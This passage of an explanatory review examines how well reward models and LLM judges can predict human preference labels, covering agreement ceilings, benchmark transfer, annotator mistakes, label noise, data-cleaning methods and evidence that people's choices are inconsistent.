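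The models thus seem roughly as good as a human annotator, but that isn't near the highest correlation a model could reach. Zhang and colleagues average ratings across annotators, and an average is less noisy than one person's rating. Suppose each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise. If two annotators have a correlation of 0.325, a model that predicted the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of three annotators. The best LLM judge's correlation was less than half of that.

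### Strength of preference

Preference models match human choices much more often when the human preference is strong. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta had annotators record how much better the chosen response was. Their reward model for helpfulness matched 80.7% of choices marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better" and 60.9% of those marked "slightly better". When annotators saw a negligible difference or were unsure, it matched 54.7%. The overall figure of 63.2% is an average weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

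The Bradley–Terry model predicts that agreement will be higher when the two options' scores are further apart. Even a perfect model will match only 95% of human choices when the score difference is 3, and 55% when it is 0.2. On a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, its accuracy would be 75%. Dropping the close pairs would raise that to 95% without any change to the model or the people.

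A model's confidence can also help identify the easier pairs. In the memory study, the fitted model was right on 83.7% of the half of pairs where it was most confident, and on 88.8% of the most confident quarter. A developer could use the model's predictions for those pairs and ask people about the rest.

Strong preferences aren't always easy to predict, though. The LLM judges in the memory study matched human choices less than 60% of the time, even though people had a strong preference in every test pair. People can feel strongly about a difference that a model ignores or weighs in the opposite direction.

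### Judgements by experts

In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety experiments. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name.) The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs they labelled with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match 77% of the labels, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 60%.

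In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results don't show that the newer models are worse than Fable 5. They also give little sign that general progress in AI has brought models closer to these researchers' preferences.

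Training on experts' judgements seems to help models match their preferences. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own preprints. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairwise preferences, removed ties and held out 5,000 pairs for testing. A reward model trained on the biologists' ratings matched 69% of their preferences for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for how likely a hypothesis was to be true. For social scientists, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%.

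Existing models did much worse. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 49% on novelty, 53% on feasibility and 55% on probability. An LLM judge with web search scored 43% on novelty, partly because LLM judges rated each hypothesis separately and often gave both members of a pair nearly the same score. When the researchers had LLM judges compare the two hypotheses directly, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, but the answers changed with the wording of the question.

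Bao and colleagues say that their reward models exceed human agreement, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from reviewers who judged conference submissions, not the hypotheses in this study, and used different criteria. No second scientist rated the same hypotheses, so the study has no comparable figure for human agreement.

### Earlier results and later progress

Figures from a few years ago were similar. The reward models described by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 matched 72.4% of choices by the annotators whose labels they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other annotators. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues, reports from the same year that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the people who labelled the company's early preference data only about 63% of the time.

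LLM judges seemed more promising at first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The chatbots in that study ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained to follow instructions, so many comparisons had an obvious winner. Prolific reports that the models in HUMAINE have since become closer in quality and that more comparisons are now near ties on substance. An LLM judge that agrees with humans 60% of the time in 2026 may therefore be judging harder pairs than GPT-4 did.

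Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, published 16,038 votes by 6,120 Arena visitors on the answers of 20 leading language models. With ties excluded, the best reward model tested matched 66.6% of the votes, and the best combination of LLM judges matched 68.6%. A year later, the strongest standard model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series matched 77.3% of the same votes, and an experimental version matched 79.8%.

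Such a score also indicates how predictable the votes are. If none of them leaked into the training data, they must be at least about 80% predictable, even though no human agreement rate exists for them. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of thirteen words with benchmark prompts, and a stricter second check found no contamination. HUMAINE's limit could still be lower because it uses other participants and whole conversations, but 66% is not a general limit on predicting people's choices between chatbots.

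### Why benchmark scores do not carry over

Many published claims about reward models are based on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 93.7% on RewardBench, but 70.6% on the 2024 Arena votes, 61.9% on the newer Arena votes in *DualEval*, and about 50% on scientists' ratings of novelty.

Part of the drop comes from how benchmark makers choose their pairs. RewardBench includes pairs of correct and faulty code, and pairs where one response rightly refuses a request and the other doesn't. Its makers also checked the labels by hand. Liu and colleagues reviewed several benchmarks and noted that the pairs carried a strong preference signal. When nearly everyone would choose the same response, a good model can score close to 100%. Raw votes also include pairs on which people are almost evenly divided.

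Frick and colleagues also note that benchmark makers often produce the worse response artificially, by altering a good one or by changing the prompt to force an error. A reward model can learn to spot such errors without learning to choose between two competent answers that each have some weakness. Most of the Arena votes are choices between two competent answers, because the researchers selected strong models that had already been through preference training.

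Benchmarks often rank reward models in a different order than human votes do, which can't be explained only by the benchmarks being easier. Liu and colleagues report that the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4% on RewardBench but 52.3% on the 2024 Arena votes, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, scores lower on RewardBench, at 86.7%, but reaches 67.7% on the votes. Narrow development may partly explain this, since 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or were trained on very similar data, and the field may have become good at one type of test.

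Frick and colleagues also tested which scores predict how useful a reward model is for training. They trained nine copies of the same language model, each with a different reward model, put the copies on Arena and collected 12,190 votes. Four copies did no better than the original language model. Of the measures that the researchers computed from the 2024 votes, pairwise accuracy best predicted how well a copy did. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with success, though nine reward models are too few to measure such relationships precisely.

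In the same experiment, the best reward model agreed with only 66.6% of single votes, but it ranked the 20 language models almost as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Its errors on single pairs largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. Reproducing the ranking well, however, was almost unrelated to how well a reward model worked for training a language model. Training depends on the score of each response, so errors that cancel out in a ranking can still train the language model toward worse responses.

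## Disagreement caused by human error

When a reward model disagrees with a person's choice, the person may have made a mistake. Annotators sometimes click the wrong button, skim a long response or believe a false statement. These errors are hard to count because researchers rarely check with the annotator. They usually treat a label as wrong if other people or models would have chosen differently, but that can also be true when the annotator has unusual taste.

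### What counts as an error

A choice is a user error if the chooser would take it back after learning what went wrong. In a *slip*, the person records a choice they didn't mean to make, perhaps because they confused left and right. *Inattention* means choosing without properly reading the responses. In a *misreading*, the person read the request and the responses but misunderstood at least one of them. With a *false belief*, the person understood both responses but was wrong about the facts.

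A confirmation screen might not help much with slips, even though these should be the easiest errors to catch because annotators know what they meant to choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that most people don't notice when an experimenter swaps their choice for the other response. To check for inattention, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rated these below the other response more than 97% of the time, so few were clicking at random. But even someone who skims would notice an answer to the wrong question, so the check provides little evidence about milder inattention.

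False beliefs are the hardest to catch because the annotator has no reason to doubt the choice. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of responses themselves and found more factual errors than their annotators had reported, especially in assertive text. When the researchers told the chatbots to sound uncertain, annotators reported more factual errors than usual, but the researchers found fewer.

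A false belief makes a choice a user error only if the person would have chosen differently without it. For example, someone who asks when a bridge opened might prefer a confident answer with the wrong year to a hesitant one with the right year. If they would switch on learning the correct year, the choice was an error, even though it was reasonable given what they knew. It was not an error if they would keep their choice because the rest of the answer is so much better.

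Someone who likes both responses equally might also switch when questioned, but that shows indifference, not a mistake. For the same reason, asking people how confident they are is a poor substitute for the test. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, mostly about risky choices, with more than 4,000 people. Low confidence often meant that people were nearly indifferent or doubted that a gamble would turn out well.

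Bernheim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: misunderstanding the options, pursuing the wrong objectives, and failing to pick the option that best meets one's own objectives. They doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood everything had the wrong objectives. The take-back test avoids this problem by leaving the objectives to the chooser.

### Asking people to reconsider

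In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The standard rules included transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The economists also listed the opposite of each standard rule, in case participants would endorse anything they were shown. Participants endorsed the standard rules 85% of the time and the opposites 10%. They then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone, and many changed the choice.

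Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a common interpretation that people who stick to their choices mean them. Bayle and colleagues suggest instead that some of the remaining rules are so complicated that people don't see the conflict even when someone points it out. The take-back test can therefore miss errors that are hard to explain, such as when an annotator chooses a flawed proof and stands by it because they can't follow why it fails.

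Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, ran a similar test on language data. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, the four judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them, and upheld 88.6% of their own.

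The paper counts a label as an error if none of the people who gave it upheld their explanation. By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 37.6% of items, which must rest on a looser count, because 129 labels can affect at most 26% of the items. After the researchers removed explanations that their writers no longer upheld, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so errors explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because another person's explanation persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake.

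### The reliability of Anthropic's labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study for preference data. It examined HH, Anthropic's dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, which includes the dating example. The study used eight reward models with high RewardBench scores as outside judges and counted how many agreed with each label.

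| Reward models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

All eight reward models contradicted about 7% of the labels, and most contradicted another 19%. The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three people relabelled every pair and gave reasons. Unlike the original annotators, they could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. They agreed with a label more often when more of the reward models agreed with it.

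The researchers identified six reasons the labels were unreliable by reading the relabellers' notes on three types of pair: those where both the eight models and most relabellers opposed the original label, those where most relabellers called both responses bad, and those where the relabellers disagreed among themselves.

Of the six sources of disagreement, only mislabelling is human error. Three others are differences between people. Some questions are highly subjective, such as what to visit in San Diego. People also apply different criteria, for example when one response answers directly and the other asks a follow-up question. They have different thresholds too, so they may agree on what is wrong with a response but not on whether it matters. These three sources account for 94% of the cases where the relabellers disagreed, and mislabelling accounts for 2%. The remaining two sources are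 pairs where both responses are harmful and pairs where both are false or irrelevant.

The paper attributes 64% of the pairs where all eight models and the relabelling majority opposed the label to mislabelling. The published percentages fit 21 of 33 such pairs, which would be about half of the 40 sampled from the group where all eight models opposed the label. Since that group makes up 7.1% of the dataset, this suggests that roughly 4% of HH labels are mistakes that all eight models contradict. One passage in the paper instead describes the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, which the data can't show. Mistaken labels that some reward models agree with would add to the 4%, and the study doesn't estimate how many there are.

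The 4% may also include choices that weren't mistakes. The researchers counted a label as a mistake if the relabellers could argue that the other response was better, which is a weaker standard than the take-back test. In one case, a user whose friend has lost a relative asks how to organise a funeral service. The original annotator preferred the advice to contact a funeral provider, while the relabellers preferred the advice to ask the friend first. Many people would stand by either choice. In another pair that all eight models contradicted, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the chosen response suggests asking the dog. The annotator may have misread it or liked the joke.

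### Whether the reward models share a bias

The eight reward models might all contradict a label because they share biases, not because the label is wrong. Seven build on the Llama or Mistral families of language models. At least six were trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and at least five were trained partly on HH itself. If each model independently contradicted 30% of labels, all eight would do so on fewer than one pair in 10,000. They actually do so on 7.1% of pairs, so they must be responding to the same things, which could be human mistakes or features that all of them overvalue.

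The relabelling addresses part of this objection. On most of the sampled pairs where all eight models' predictions contradicted the original label, a majority of three people also disagreed with it, so the contradictions didn't come only from a bias peculiar to models. But the relabellers might share the models' preferences, for example for fuller answers, and they hadn't held the conversations themselves. A majority against the label is also what one would expect if the original annotator had made no mistake but had a minority preference.

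In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH preference dataset alone. On average, the models scored the rejected response higher on about 25% of their training pairs. In a separate validation set, GPT-4's judgements matched only 16.4% of the 500 labels that the models' scores contradicted most strongly, 54.4% of those with a score difference near zero, and 95.6% of those the scores supported most strongly. In one of the most strongly contradicted pairs, "That's a tough one" was labelled as better than a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

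These results show that the reward models don't contradict labels at random, but not that a quarter of the labels are errors. If any two people agree 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and the HH annotators did, even the best possible predictor will contradict between 24% and 37% of labels, by the bounds derived earlier. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for all of the contradicted labels in both studies.

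### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random errors weaken a preference in the data but don't reverse it. Suppose people choose the more popular option with probability p, and errors then flip a share ε of the labels at random. The probability that a label names the more popular option becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as the fraction of flipped labels, ε, is below one half, the more popular option stays ahead. If 20% of labels are flipped, an option preferred 80% of the time appears to be preferred 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data with these errors would estimate a score difference of 0.75 instead of 1.39, but it would still rank the two options correctly.

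With limited data, errors also make the ranking less certain. On a close pair, flipping 20% of labels shrinks the more popular option's lead to 60% of its original size but leaves the random variation about the same. A developer then needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noise-free versions. The predicted scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

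A preference model's accuracy can fall slowly as labeling errors increase. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a RewardBench accuracy of 84.3% without added noise, and 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2% with 25%, 50% and 75% random label noise. Accuracy falls to 53.2% when all labels are random. With two possible labels, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so 75% noise would make about 37.5% of labels wrong.

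Wu tested this in more detail on HH. He flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels and trained two types of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. He repeated each run several times and left the test labels unchanged. The smaller model's pairwise accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance.

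The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved at 16.3% flips in the smaller model and at 32.6% in the larger one. The formula above predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and at about 15% for a pair on which 95% of people agree, so it fits the smaller model better. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Commercial reward models are also usually larger than both.

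Label errors can also change how a model ranks individual pairs while barely affecting its accuracy. When 10% of the training labels were flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels, although its accuracy was almost the same. When 50% were flipped, its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length, so a reward model can favour long responses even when its training labels contain no information about preferences.

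To see how flipped labels affect the use of a reward model, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. With unaltered labels, picking improved the grade by 0.335. With 50% of labels flipped, it was no better than picking at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. They would rise whatever they measured, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 8. The comparison also favours the model trained on unaltered labels, because that model is also the grader.

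In a further experiment, Wu chose which 30% of labels to flip. Both models lost nearly all of the signal when the flipped pairs were those with the smallest score differences, but kept most of it when they were those with the largest. In the smaller model, flipping the closest pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the pairs furthest apart. This matters because annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

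The result is surprising because unexpected labels change the scores in a Bradley–Terry model most, so wrong labels on clear pairs should do more harm. The paper doesn't explain how the score differences used to select the pairs were computed, so the size of the effect needs confirmation.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length, so that shorter responses seemed better. It tested several versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped, a version designed to handle noise did worse than ordinary DPO. Corrections for random noise may therefore fail when annotators all make the same mistake.

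### Repairing the data

One approach is to find unreliable people instead of unreliable labels. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing chatbot users responses from two language models, one better than the other. Attentive users should prefer the better model more often, while careless users should pick each about equally often. If attentive users choose the better model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, does so with probability

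½ + η(μ − ½)

Cai and Li cannot observe η, so they estimate it by expectation–maximisation. The first step uses a guess about how attentiveness varies across users to estimate how attentive each user is. The second uses those estimates to improve the guess, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

Users' choices alone don't determine both μ, the probability that a fully attentive user chooses the better model, and η, the user's attentiveness. A user with μ = 0.6 and η = 1 chooses the better model 60% of the time, and so does a user with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. The method therefore needs outside information about μ, such as a few dozen expert labels. It also needs a clear difference between the models. If μ = 0.74, an attentive user should choose the better model about 37 times in 50 and a careless one about 25 times, a gap of more than three standard deviations. If μ =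 0.5, both should choose it about 25 times.

In the experiments, which used simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised a trained model's win rate over its starting point from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. It did not help when the two response models were equally good. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, and the careless users' choices were random. Real users may have stable reasons to prefer the weaker model, such as its shorter answers, and the method would mistake them for careless users.

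Yeh and colleagues instead cleaned HH according to the sources they had found. Their source-aware method flips the labels that all eight reward models contradict. It removes harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses in those pairs are often bad, and it keeps the subjective cases. GPT-4o compared a language model trained on the cleaned data with one trained on the original data, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77% of 100 prompts. Because ties count as successes, a model with responses identical to the original's would score 100%.

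Another reward model gave the responses an average score of 7.32 after source-aware cleaning and 5.30 without it. But flipping every label that most of the eight models contradicted raised the average to 7.40, so taking the causes into account brought no measurable benefit. These scores could also rise because the cleaning brings the data closer to the scoring tendencies that reward models share. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but it appears to test each model on its own version of the data. Flipping labels that models contradict makes choices easier to predict, whether or not the original labels were mistakes.

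*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on four datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. The table shows the average reward-model score of the language models trained in one set of these tests. In that set, a pair was suspect if its label contradicted most of a committee of six reward models.

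| Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove the pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2. They found that many had poor prompts, such as greetings and vague questions, and that some had correct labels. Removing pairs with poor prompts helps even if their labels are correct, whereas flipping a correct label creates an error.

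Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the average score on all four datasets. Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Two methods ignored the labels and kept prompts that were complex or varied. On HH they scored 6.72 and 6.77, higher than most methods that looked for wrong labels, so some of the benefit of cleaning is unrelated to human error. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without ground truth they can't measure how many wrong labels a method misses or how many correct ones it flags.

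Better methods can't fully solve this problem if each pair has only one label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a label is flipped, assuming that the true score difference d is known and that flipped and correct labels are equally common:

minimum error = 1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

People split evenly between two options with equal scores, but only 27% prefer the lower-scored option at a difference of 1, and 4.7% at a difference of 3. In practice, flipped labels are probably much rarer than correct ones, which makes it riskier to overrule a label. Suppose errors flip 5% of labels, and a label favors an option whose true score is lower by 3. The chance that the label is an error is only about 51%, because genuine minority choices produce such labels nearly as often as flips do.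 At a difference of 1, the chance is about 13%.

Yeh and colleagues suggest collecting better information at the start by letting annotators answer that both responses are bad and asking them to recheck labels that all reward models contradict. The recheck would apply the take-back test to the labels most likely to be wrong. Some annotators might change a label only because someone questioned it, so developers should also ask them to recheck labels that the reward models agree with, and compare how often they change each kind.

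## Disagreement because people choose inconsistently

An annotator sometimes likes two responses equally and picks one only because the form requires a choice. Tomorrow they might pick the other, and a reward model that predicts tomorrow's choice will then disagree with today's label, although nobody made a mistake. This differs from clicking the wrong button, which an annotator will correct on noticing the slip. How much disagreement arises from ties depends on how often people change their choices when asked again, and why they change them.

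### Two accounts of an unstable choice

*Random utility* theory assumes that each option has a stable value for a person, but that the person compares options with some noise. The Bradley–Terry model works this way when applied to a single person. If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, the person chooses A 75% of the time. If asked twice, they give the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though the values never change.

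On the other account, people have a *constructed preference*, meaning that they build an answer when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this view in 1995, and Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the classic evidence for it. Some people choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale. A "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold many considerations about a political topic and answer from whichever are salient at that moment.

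At the extreme, a person has no preference at all. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to questions on several political issues correlated only weakly with their answers when asked again. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. The low correlation doesn't prove this, because people with weak but real preferences would also change their answers often. Ghafouri and colleagues cite two later findings that strengthen his case. Answers shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option, and non-attitudes neither predict behaviour nor correlate with related opinions.

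| | Same question again | Same question in new words | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Answers change often on close pairs, rarely on clear ones | Answers change no more often than with the old wording | Approaches the person's stable ranking |
| Constructed preference | Answers can change just as under random utility | Answers shift in a direction that depends on the wording | Depends on the wordings and contexts used |
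| Non-attitude | About half the answers change | About half change, unless the wording suggests an answer | An even split, unless the layout favours one option |

Repeating a question word for word therefore can't distinguish random utility from constructed preference. A study would need both exact repeats and reworded versions, to see whether rewording changes more answers than repetition alone. None of the annotation studies below does both with the same people and material.

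### Repeated judgements

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of chatbot answers based on notes about a person's life, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

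The ceiling formula from the section on measuring agreement also applies to two choices by the same person. Agreement of 68% means that the best possible accuracy for a predictor that knows each person's tendencies is between 68% and 80%. For strong preferences alone, the range is about 74% to 85%, so the study's model, at 72.8%, could be nearly 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

These estimates are imprecise because the sample had only ten people. Even if all 75 judgements were independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which puts the possible ceilings anywhere from 57% to 87%. They weren't independent, since each person made seven or eight on average, so one erratic participant could move the overall rate by several points. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22. The Bradley–Terry model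 predicts such a gap, but these data alone are not enough to establish it.

The 68% repeat rate may also understate how consistent people were. Participants could answer "about the same", and the study counted a repeat only if they preferred the same response both times, so a tie the second time seems to count as a change. If ten of the 24 changes were ties, participants reversed themselves on only 14 of the remaining 65 pairs, a repeat rate of 78%. But some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent.

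Two other small studies suggest that inconsistency is not always random. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled instances of antithesis in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. Each labelled 80 items a second time without being told they were repeats. One gave the same label to 61 of them (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). Few changes involved the label "annoying", and for the less consistent annotator those changes went in both directions, as you would expect from noise. But the more consistent annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this looks more like a change in the annotator's standard between sessions than random variation.

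Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its causal function. In readings months apart, the expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The readings followed much the same sequence of functions but started it one step apart. A study of one reader cannot show how common this pattern is, but it does show that a person can be consistent on one question about a text and inconsistent on another. A repeat rate from one annotation task may therefore not apply to the next.

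### The magic barrier in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems have long known that people rate the same film differently on different days. They call the resulting limit on accuracy the *magic barrier*. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it from a simple model in which each rating is the person's expected rating for the item plus a random error that averages zero. A perfect system would predict the expected rating every time and still miss by the random error. The lowest possible root-mean-square error, a standard measure of the typical miss, is therefore

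magic barrier = √(average variance of a person's ratings of the same item)

If each person's repeated ratings of the same film vary with a standard deviation of one star, the lowest root-mean-square error a model can expect to achieve is one star. Using a person's old rating to predict their new one would give a larger error, about 1.4 stars, because both ratings contain noise.

To estimate the barrier, the researchers asked users of Moviepilot, a commercial film recommender, to rate again some films they had rated before. In April and May 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings, far more data than the memory study has. But the published procedure averages the squared distances of a user's two ratings of a film from their mean, which on average gives only half the true variance. If someone rates a film 6 and later 8, the procedure gives a variance of 1, while the standard correction for small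 samples gives 2. The estimated barrier is therefore too low by a factor of about 1.4, so a recommender that has already reached the real limit seems to have room to improve.

Like the ceiling on agreement, the barrier depends on what data the system has. Said and Bellogín list changing taste, personal circumstances and social influence among the causes of inconsistency, but treat them all as noise for convenience. They consider any improvement beyond the estimated barrier meaningless, because the system might only be fitting noise in the test data. But if someone gradually tires of horror films, a system that uses the date of each rating could predict part of the change. Its error could then fall below a barrier calculated for systems given only the user and the film.

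Said and Bellogín also looked for a way to identify inconsistent users without asking them to rate anything twice. They measured how much each user's ratings varied within categories of film, such as films for the same intended audience. Users whose ratings varied less within categories also tended to repeat their ratings more closely, with a correlation of 0.43 in the best version. Recommenders made smaller errors for these users too. This is partly true by construction, because someone who gives every film an 8 has no variation within categories and is easy to predict.

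### Swapped choices

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH, Anthropic's preference dataset. In half of the trials, they then explained their choice on a page that showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." In four trials per person, this was the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of these 200 swaps in their explanations, leaving 91% unreported, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went undetected.

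The explanations are more informative than the headline figure. Language models sorted them by content, and a manual check followed.

| What the explanation drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

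In 42 cases, people gave reasons for preferring a response they had just rejected. One participant rejected a factually wrong answer about the morning star, then praised it as specific and accurate. An explanation written after a choice is therefore weak evidence of why someone made that choice. Developers who ask annotators for reasons, hoping to separate considered choices from careless ones, may get plausible reasons for both.

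The experiment also suggests that people often don't remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked moments earlier, or don't check. But people can notice a swap without reporting it. In 69 cases, the participant's explanation fitted the original choice, so they had retained something of it. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have taken the wrong text for a fault in the website.

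These results don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants made each choice only once, before the swap, and someone who would pick the same response every time could still overlook a swap. Ordinary annotation also involves no swaps, so the 91% figure does not estimate the share of wrong or unstable labels. Participants agreed with the original HH labels on 56.1% of pairs, but that figure measures differences between people and would be just as low if each person's choices were perfectly stable.

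Wu cites earlier research that bears more directly on constructed preferences. When experimenters swapped the face a person had chosen for one they had rejected, the false choice influenced which faces that person chose later. Reversing people's political answers without their knowledge also shifted their voting intentions. If annotators likewise came to prefer the response they wrongly believed they had chosen, their first preference can't have been firmly settled. To test this, researchers would need to ask annotators to choose again after a swap and compare them with annotators who repeat a choice without one.

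### Similar prompts and different scores

Preference datasets rarely contain two answers from the same person to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored on a 100-point scale. The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot responses. The second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

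These rates measure inconsistency only if both halves of a pair deserve the same score. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but responses that differed, so the difference in score may reflect a real difference in quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were the same. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They reasoned that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, while a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The classification rests largely on the content of the exchange, not on evidence of what the annotator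 was thinking. An annotator could also have entered 10 instead of 100 by slipping with the rating slider. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the cases can't be used to estimate how often people rate inconsistently.

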